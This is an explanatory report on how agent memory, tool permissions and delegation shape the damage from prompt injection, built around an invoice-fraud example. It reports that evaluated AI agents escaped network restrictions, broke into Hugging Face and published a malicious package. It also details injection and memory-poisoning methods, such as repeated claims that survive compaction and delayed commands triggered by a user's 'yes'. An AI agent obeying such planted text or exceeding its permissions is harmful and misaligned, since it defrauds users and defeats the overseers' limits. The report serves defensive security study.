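# How the design of memory, tool permissions and delegation limits or widens an attack on an AI agent

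## What an agent is made of, and what it means to contain an attack

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. Besides returning text to the user, as a chatbot does, it can search a mailbox, change a record or pay a bill, and it reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Strangers can write much of what it reads, such as emails and web pages, and can use that text to redirect it. No known defence stops every such attack, so much of agent security concerns what happens after one succeeds.

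The damage then depends heavily on the agent's design, especially what it remembers between sessions, what its tools may do, and how it hands work to other agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, says that these three choices either contain or amplify an agent's vulnerabilities.

### One request, step by step

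One example of an agent is an office assistant that reads email and supplier files, sends email, pays invoices, keeps notes from one day to the next and can pass work to other agents. An employee in accounts asks it to pay the supplier invoices due this week.

An agent consists of a model, which only turns text into more text, and a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and manages its context, memory and permissions. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant notes from earlier. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request such as "search the mailbox for invoices". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the task is done.

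Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that tool results usually enter the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them. Developers intend the model to give their own instructions the most weight and outside material the least, but in practice most agents treat tool results as if they had authority. Chu calls this reversal "principal trust inversion".

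Suppose a dozen invoices arrive. The assistant can act as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, and have a sub-agent match the invoices to purchase orders. The sub-agent works in its own context and sends back a short summary, which reaches the orchestrator as more text. The orchestrator then issues the payment calls. Finally, it writes a note to persistent memory, perhaps the supplier's account number, to save a lookup next week. When the session ends, the harness discards the context, but the note remains in memory.

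OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. What the agent can reach depends on the machine it runs on, the credentials it holds and the permissions that other systems enforce.

One of the emails that the search returns is an attack. A fraudster, posing as a regular supplier, writes that the supplier has changed banks and gives the fraudster's own account number. If the assistant accepts the claim, it may pay this week's invoice to that account. It may also save the false number in memory, which is known as memory poisoning, and pass it to a sub-agent as an established fact.

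OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each handle an invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the vendor record, notices anything odd and asks a colleague. The program stops when the input falls outside its rules. The agent can interpret the correspondence and adapt when information is missing, which is why a company would want one, but it may continue where the other two would have stopped.

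### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from a fact

The assistant needs suppliers' emails for amounts and due dates, so it cannot ignore them. It has to use the information in them without obeying any instructions they contain, and language models have no dependable way to do that.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the system will later process, and never interacts with the system directly. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's screening software approve it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built.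 They argued that retrieving outside material for a model blurs the line between data and instructions, and that processing a retrieved page is close to running a stranger's code.

The supplier's email is an indirect injection that is hard for any filter to catch, because it needs no hidden text or strange command. "Please use the new account from now on" is an ordinary sentence in business correspondence, and this one differs from a legitimate request only in being false.

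Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. They use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never executes the data. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same cure for language models. A model receives one sequence of tokens, or fragments of words, and predicts the next, with no separate inputs for commands and data. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority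 on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Developers label the text they feed to a model. Markers show which part comes from the user and which from a tool, and training teaches the model to rank one above the other. But the style of the text seems to affect the model's internal representation of roles more than the labels do. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model attributes to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the labels determined the role, the classifiers should have classified the messages as "tool" almost every time. Instead, across four models, they gave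 "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%.

Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the injected command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. The four models in the labelling test had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may distinguish the roles better. Still, the result fits David C's account that labels add a distinction the underlying mechanism does not have.

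### Scope, least privilege and the enforcement point

If the model may mistake the fraudster's sentence for the employee's, some of the protection has to be outside the model. Security engineers start from the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or trigger after compromising one component. For the office assistant, that could mean the whole mailbox, the supplier files, outgoing email and the company's bank account. David C suggests a blunt way to estimate it, which is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

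The blast radius depends on the agent's scope, meaning the resources and actions it may use. The classic rule for setting scope is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs. The rule dates back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because an agent's task changes from one request to the next. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) therefore argues that permissions should follow the user's current purpose. On that view, the office assistant should have the payment tool while it pays invoices, but not when the employee only wants a summary of the morning's mail.

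An injected instruction may override a scope that is written only into the model's instructions. Enforcing the scope requires an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. NIST, the US standards institute, divides this job between a "policy decision point", which decides whether to grant access, and a "policy enforcement point", which carries out the decision. This section uses "enforcement point" for both, because the distinction matters less here than where the control is placed. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system itself, for example, enforces a limit on payments.

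Díaz and colleagues describe how such code works at Google, where it is called a policy engine. It intercepts every action the agent proposes, checks it against fixed rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. One sample rule blocks any purchase above $500 and requires the user's confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. Another stops the agent from emailing outsiders without the user's approval when it has just processed data from a source known to be suspicious. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* covers a later Google design in which similar code can refuse a manipulated request for a $10,000 refund before any money moves.

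These controls are deterministic, so the same call in the same circumstances gets the same answer, however persuasive the text that led to it. Probabilistic controls make a bad outcome less likely but don't rule it out. For example, developers train models on attacks so that the models learn to ignore them, and run classifiers, often smaller models, that check inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. These controls handle context and unfamiliar phrasing better than deterministic ones, but a novel attack can still fool them. Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own where an action is critical or irreversible.

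Deterministic controls fail differently, because they stop only what their rules describe. Google's sample rule would let a fraudulent $90 invoice through unquestioned. Díaz and colleagues concede the general difficulty, giving the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email, which may be exactly what the user wanted or may be theft of the document. OpenAI gives an example with no attacker, in which an invoice agent sees that a subscription it depends on is about to lapse and renews it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

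A spending limit is a poor defence against the false bank details. A better rule would let the assistant pay only accounts listed in the company's supplier register, and prevent it from editing the register. The payment would then fail even if the model followed the email's instructions. The drawback is that when a supplier really does change banks, a person has to check the change and enter it. The Frontier Model Forum expects trade-offs of this kind, and suggests adding probabilistic controls where deterministic ones alone would reduce usefulness too much. That seems right for everyday errors and low stakes. For an action like a bank transfer, the hard limit has to come first, because without it nothing would stop the payment if a classifier missed the email.

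### Reach, duration and spread

"Contain" and "amplify" are too vague for comparing designs, so this report uses three more definite measures. No standard defines them as a set, and they are used here only for comparison.

| Measure | What it describes | Supplier email, small effect | Supplier email, large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the attacker can touch | The assistant drafts one payment, which the bank rules reject | The assistant can pay any account and read the whole mailbox |
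| Duration | How long the effect lasts | The false number disappears with the session | The number stays in memory and redirects every later invoice |
| Spread | How many agents or users it affects | One assistant working for one employee | Sub-agents and colleagues' assistants take up the same number |

A design contains an attack if it lowers one or more of these measures after an injection has succeeded, and amplifies the attack if it raises them. If a design lowers one measure and raises another, the comparison has to include both. A filter that catches half of all malicious emails is useful, but it does not contain attacks in this sense, because the emails that get past it do as much harm as before.

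Reach is the term with the closest equivalents in published guidance. OpenAI separates an agent's "reachable surface" (the data, systems and actions open to it) from its "effective blast radius" (the harm still possible once controls apply) and its "maximum completed effect" (the worst outcome it can produce before someone or something else must decide). Separating them is useful because a control can reduce one without changing another. If an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the sensitive records it has already read might still leave by another permitted route.

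Chu sorts attacks by duration, the gap between planting and harm, which can fall within one run of the model, within one session, or across sessions through stored memory. A further class covers slow drift and triggers buried in a model's training, which lie outside the three design decisions. Attacks that cross sessions are hard to catch because the planting resembles an ordinary memory write, the harm begins with an ordinary read, and neither session holds evidence of both. Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 found no benchmark that tested these attacks, although one person classified all the papers and another might have classified some differently.

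Broadly, tool permissions determine what an attack can reach, memory determines how long it lasts, and delegation determines how far it spreads. There are exceptions, two of which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. An assistant that both reads and sends email could pass an injection on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does, without any delegation. And when several applications share one memory, an entry that one of them writes can reach all the others.

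## Why design matters even as models resist attacks better

Limiting an attack's reach, duration and spread takes work and can make an agent less useful, so it is worth doing only if attacks on the model keep succeeding. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Current models still follow injected instructions some of the time.
2. Attackers can try repeatedly.
3. A compromised agent can do only what its permissions allow.

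If all three hold, the agent's permissions set a ceiling on the damage, even when the model fails.

### How often injections still succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models for a share of $40,000. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote part of a marketing email and tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

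In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Software checked the action from the agent's tool calls, and a language model judged the reply. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that worked through tools, as the office assistant does, and 2.5% against coding agents.

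These figures are lower than the rate of harmful actions because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in roughly half of those. If the office assistant pays a fraudster and then tells the employee, the money has still gone, but the employee has a chance to recall it.

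Other features of the competition push the figures up. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they were trying to cause, which a real attacker seldom does. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They ran each attack only once per model during the competition, and many of the successful attacks failed when they reran them later.

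Models from different developers shared these weaknesses. The 44 attacks collected from successes against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a science test correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks against it, and the correlation was not statistically significant. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable it is.

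Developers have since replaced many of those models, and some of the newer ones resist attacks much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for the later GPT-6 Astra describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

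The result depends heavily on the test, however. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, compared with the model's 0.5% on that benchmark. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 7.03% to 2.09%. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to a separate VentureBeat report. A company therefore cannot assume that a figure from one setting applies to its own.

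### Defences against attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate can also mean that nobody has yet attacked a defence properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

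The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead repeatedly proposed an attack, scored how the defended system responded, and used the score to improve the next proposal. In one version a language model suggested the changes, and in another over 500 people competed to find attacks by hand.

One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious step as something the system had to do before it could complete the user's request, so repeating the request did not help. The search also raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% on a fixed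 benchmark to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also tested four classifiers that scan for injections. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, as the supplier's email does, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have stopped a lot of genuine correspondence.

These percentages are not comparable with the competition's 0.5% to 8.5%. They broadly measure how often an attacker succeeds after a long search, whereas the competition counted every failed attempt. Nasr and colleagues also wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take, so they gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the classifier tests, access to the classifier's confidence score. A fraudster sending invoices would usually have less computing power and information.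 On a selected subset of the tests, though, human participants with only limited information about the systems collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

### What repeated attempts do to a small probability

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

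1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At the lowest attack success rate in the competition, *p* = 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The chance passes 50% after 139 attempts. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it reaches 59% after ten attempts.

An email costs almost nothing to send. A fraudster who emails 1,000 companies once each, with a 0.5% chance of success at each, can expect about five successes. That expected number holds even if the outcomes are related, but the 39% assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next.

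The table below compares the formula's predictions with published test results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on another Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security and VentureBeat report the figures for other Claude models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
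|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and far too high when there are many attempts. This is probably because *p* is an average over easy and hard targets. Once an attacker has broken the easy ones, most further attempts are on targets that attacks rarely break. In the competition, for example, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If the whole 0.5% came from those 13, with equal chances in each and attempts spread evenly, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts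 on a randomly chosen scenario would be about 27%, compared with the formula's 39%.

But an attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* as the attempts go on, as the adaptive search did. In the competition, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. For some models they grew faster at times, probably because participants had found a good strategy and reused it. Defenders can learn too, for instance by blocking a sender after a suspicious email.

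The 39% is therefore a rough guide rather than a forecast. But repeated attempts help the attacker in all of these tests. Even with safeguards on, an attacker given 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time, according to VentureBeat.

### What permissions add

A better model lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while permissions limit the loss when one does. By the same formula, cutting *p* from 0.5% to 0.2% reduces the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts from 39% to 18%. But if the office assistant can pay any account, a successful attack can still take just as much money. A payment system that accepts only accounts in the supplier register blocks the transfer even when the attack fools the model.

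According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection may do little to an agent with narrow tool permissions in a closed environment, but the same injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, takes a similar view in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. It advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

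### Objections to the argument

The best evidence that better models could make strict limits unnecessary is Anthropic's result for Opus 5 in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running the model succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for scenarios the tests left out instead of choosing at random.

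Recorded incidents give the objection some support. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection tops OWASP's list because practitioners rank it there, and that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had so far found easier ways to steal, so it is weak evidence for either side.

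How well a model needs to resist attacks depends on what the agent can do. If an assistant only drafts calendar entries, a 0.2% attack success rate may be acceptable, and a company could reasonably relax its limits. That rate is harder to accept for an agent that pays invoices, especially as a model that never obeyed a planted command might still act on a false but plausible notice about new bank details. Limits in the payment system also stay in place when a company changes models, sometimes for a cheaper one. Resistance can differ widely between models, and attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

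A second difficulty is that strict limits block legitimate work along with attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that granting each permission only for the task that needs it, and revoking it straight afterwards, gets in the way of recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. It wants deterministic controls, such as hard limits on tools and actions, to be combined with probabilistic ones, such as classifiers, which would reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits.

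The findings of Nasr and colleagues fit this division of labour. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers worth having because these are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, but their own attacks got through even when they combined several classifiers.

Even well-chosen permissions allow some harm, because an attacker can misuse actions the agent needs for its job. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around such actions. An assistant that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read, and the attack on the contract deadline required nothing more. Likewise, the supplier register would not stop an inflated invoice from a supplier already on it. Permissions limit the damage, but an attack can still be as harmful as the worst action they allow. Concern about this is growing, and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence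 than it needs, rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 list.

Bugs in the enforcement code can also make an agent's real permissions wider than its written ones. OWASP's roundup of AI security incidents for the third quarter of 2026, summarised by SC Media, includes an example. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their network restrictions, partly by exploiting the company's internal store of software packages. They then used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its production machines. In another case, an Anthropic agent under evaluation published a malicious package to a public software registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials this exposed to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

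The agents in both cases were pursuing evaluation tasks, not obeying a fraudster's email, so the incidents don't show how often injection works. They do show that the third premise needs a qualification, because permissions limit an agent only as far as the software enforces them, and a capable agent may find gaps in that enforcement on its own. OWASP presents the roundup as a selection of major incidents, so it can't show how common such escapes are. SC Media reported that OWASP's first-quarter roundup attributed many of the risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws more than to conventional software bugs.

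OWASP's third-quarter roundup still recommends external limits after the July escape: stronger network isolation, narrowly scoped credentials, control over who can publish software, and monitoring. It warns that restrictions written into a prompt cannot reliably contain an agent on their own. Narrow credentials help even when an agent gets past the network restrictions, because it can still open only what those credentials allow, unless it finds others.

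## How false entries get into an agent's memory

An agent with no persistent memory loses the supplier's email when the session ends, but one that keeps notes may still have the fraudster's account number months later, when nobody remembers the email it came from.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into three parts. The store holds the saved entries. The write function turns text in the agent's context into a change to the store. The retrieval function takes a query, such as the user's latest request, and returns some of the entries. An outside attacker usually has no access to the store, but can put text where the agent will read it, so that the write function saves it and the retrieval function later returns it.

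*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, adds the order of events. Let *M*ₜ be the memory after session *t*, *x*ₜ the user's request in that session, and *τ*ₜ the record of everything that happened in it, including tool results. Retrieval (*ρ*) comes before the session and writing (*U*) after it:

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the set of entries the agent receives for session *t*. If a false statement gets into the record of session 5, the write function may store it in *M*₅, and any later session can then retrieve it. If the agent acts on the false entry, the record of that later session may also go into memory, so the effect can grow without another message from the attacker.

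Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software converts every entry and query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then returns the few entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It is therefore most likely to return a note about a supplier's bank details when someone asks the assistant to pay that supplier.

Dash and colleagues distinguish three types of long-term memory:

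- **Factual memory** holds statements about the user or the world, such as a supplier's account number.
- **Experience memory** holds records of past tasks and how they turned out, such as a note that last month's invoices went through after the assistant matched them to purchase orders.
- **Procedural memory** holds instructions that the agent can load and follow, such as a saved routine for paying invoices.

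They consider procedural memory the most damaging to poison, because it directs what the agent does, while the other two only inform its reasoning.

### How memory poisoning differs from related attacks

An ordinary prompt injection has to be in the agent's context every time it takes effect, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The two can be stages of one attack, as when an injected command tells the agent to save something, and researchers don't always separate them. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies malicious instructions in memory files and stored preferences as a form of prompt injection. But a memory attack doesn't need a command, since a false fact that the agent finds useful is enough.

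A false memory has to resemble a user's later request to be useful to an attacker, so a text that works well as an injection may work badly as a memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent an injection from an existing benchmark to agents with long-term memory. The agents saved it about as often as they saved texts written to poison memory, but in later sessions they acted on it at most 16.7% of the time, partly because the users' requests seldom retrieved it.

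Poisoning an agent's memory is less predictable for an attacker than the older attack of poisoning a fixed document collection. Many AI systems search a set of documents and add the best matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who gets a document into the set can expect the system to return its text unchanged. Agent memory software, by contrast, often selects what to keep and rewrites it before storing it.

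*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentPoison, an earlier attack that attaches a trigger phrase to malicious content, on a personal assistant. The attack succeeded 72% of the time when the memory store kept text word for word, but only 31%, 2% and 2% of the time on three memory systems that extract and rewrite text. These systems often dropped the trigger as noise, reworded it, or saved it separately from the malicious content.

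Memory is the easier target in one respect, because the attacker may not need a trigger phrase. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that false records can lastingly change the behaviour of agents that learn from records of their own past work, even without such a phrase.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what starts a write and who decides its content.

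The simplest way to write to an agent's memory is an **explicit instruction**. A user tells the agent to remember a preference, and that instruction both triggers the write and determines what is saved. The model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is reading, so it may also follow a similar sentence on a web page. Once the model decides to save an entry, typically nothing checks it before it is stored. In one variant, the attacker plants text instructing the agent to save the entry only after the user says something like "yes" or "sure", which users often say anyway.

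Under a **standing write policy**, the developer's instructions tell the agent to save whatever meets a general description. Any incoming text can then trigger a write, and the model decides what qualifies. The policy is often vague. In the version that Dash and colleagues examined, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had instructions like "save relevant or important information". A false statement can fit that description as well as a true one, and the model may lose track of whether a statement came from the user or a stranger.

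**Compaction**, the compression of a long context, starts when the context nears its size limit or the session ends. The model summarises what has happened and the harness saves the summary. The compaction instructions and the way the model summarises determine what the summary keeps. The instructions usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a false claim several times in different words. A long enough message can also trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context.

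The fourth channel turns **experience into a reusable skill**. When an agent completes an unfamiliar task, recovers from an error or receives a correction, it may decide to save the steps as a procedure for next time. (If the user asks for the skill, the write belongs to the first channel.) Nothing checks the procedure before the agent saves it, so the agent saves any harmful step along with the others. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so later steps may depend on the harmful one.

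The supplier's false bank details could enter memory through any of these channels, but the standing policy is the best fit. Suppose the developer has told the office assistant to save supplier details that will help with future payments. While looking for this week's invoices, the assistant reads the email about the new account. The number is relevant to future payments, so the assistant saves a note with the supplier's name and the new number.

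The following week, the employee asks the assistant to pay the same supplier. The retrieval function returns the note because it resembles the request. The note probably no longer shows that it was based only on an unverified message from outside the company, and the model treats it as established information. If the payment goes through, the assistant may also save a record of a successful payment to that account. The attack takes only one email and could succeed even if the company had no invoice to pay when that email arrived.

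### Attacks by a fellow user

The best-known attack on agent memory is MINJA, short for "memory injection". In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that many users share an agent and its memory, and that the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. The agent saves past questions with its reasoning and retrieves the most similar ones as worked examples when a new question arrives.

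The attacker tries to make the agent answer questions about one thing as if they were about another. In a hospital, a request for patient A's prescription might return patient B's. To cause this, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent reasons from this claim, and the exchange goes into memory. The attacker then repeats the request, shortening the claim each time, until the saved question looks like any other question about patient A.

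Dong and colleagues tested this on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a general question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the planted reasoning, which they count as a successful injection. Afterwards, 76.8% of the victims' queries also produced the planted reasoning.

MINJA's injection rate, often quoted as "over 95%", was that high in all six combinations of agent, model and dataset, but its attack success rate, often quoted as "over 70%", was that high in only three. The lowest attack success rate was 57%, on a set of intensive-care records called MIMIC-III. Dong and colleagues used research agents and benchmark data, although Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, writes that the injection rates came from "production agents".

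The agents' memories also started nearly empty, with at most four entries, and gained 30 to 50 harmless queries during the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%. In the two other settings they tested, it stayed above 80%.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, re-examined the attack on a medical-records agent, with and without correct entries already in its memory. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the memory started with six entries, two of which were correct answers about the victim, success fell to about 7% against GPT-4o-mini and 0% against Llama. It rose to 38% and 27%, respectively, when the researchers attacked with more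 queries and let the agent retrieve ten entries at a time instead of three.

This small test used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false claim. It measured similarity by counting the letters that differ between two texts, while Dong and colleagues compared embeddings. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack, but they didn't test one.

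The two sets of results are consistent if the content of the existing entries matters more than their number. The harmless queries that Dong and colleagues added were unrelated to the victim, so they seldom competed with the false entries for retrieval, whereas two correct entries about the same patient competed directly. By the same reasoning, an office assistant that already holds several notes with a supplier's real account number may be harder to fool. But the fraudster claims in the email that the details have changed, and a memory system that replaces old facts with new ones could delete the correct number.

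### Attacks by an outsider

MINJA requires the attacker to have or steal an account on the shared agent. The supplier impersonator has no such account and can only send email. Torres and colleagues designed their attack, GhostWriter, for an attacker with the same limited access. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. The supplier fraud would work the same way, with an account number instead of an address.

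The researchers wrote 16 scenarios that delivered false content by email or calendar invitation, and tested five memory systems with four models each. Every agent first processed a simulated five-day working week, so its memory held ordinary contacts, meetings and deadlines. The agents saved the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it in about 60% of tests. The save rate was so high in large part because the agents process every incoming message into memory. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two systems that transform messages before saving them, lost any of the false content.

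ExpeL was the hardest to mislead, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks, and Torres and colleagues think it treats them as examples rather than established facts. But ExpeL did badly against the ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded 92% of the time against it and almost never against three of the other systems. A system's resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to the other.

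An attacker can also plant the content on a web page. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* describes eTAMP, an attack published in April 2026. An agent views a manipulated product page, and the resulting memory affects its later tasks on other sites. Agents were up to eight times as susceptible when the researchers made the browser unreliable, for example by dropping clicks or garbling text.

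MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, covers a wider range of material, including files, web pages and Slack messages. It tests attacks across two sessions, which no benchmark in Chu's survey did. After the first session, it checks the agent's memory for the planted instruction. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the instruction is present. In the second session, the agent receives a related request. The retrieval success rate is the share of successful writes that then influence the agent's behaviour.

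Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research. The average attack success rate was 50.46% and the average retrieval success rate was 41.05%. For each kind of attack, the chance that it works from start to finish is the product of its two rates, because the retrieval rate covers only cases in which the write succeeded.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and later used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved and later used |
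|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until compaction | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the write policy | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |
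| Average | 34.3% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 42.7% |

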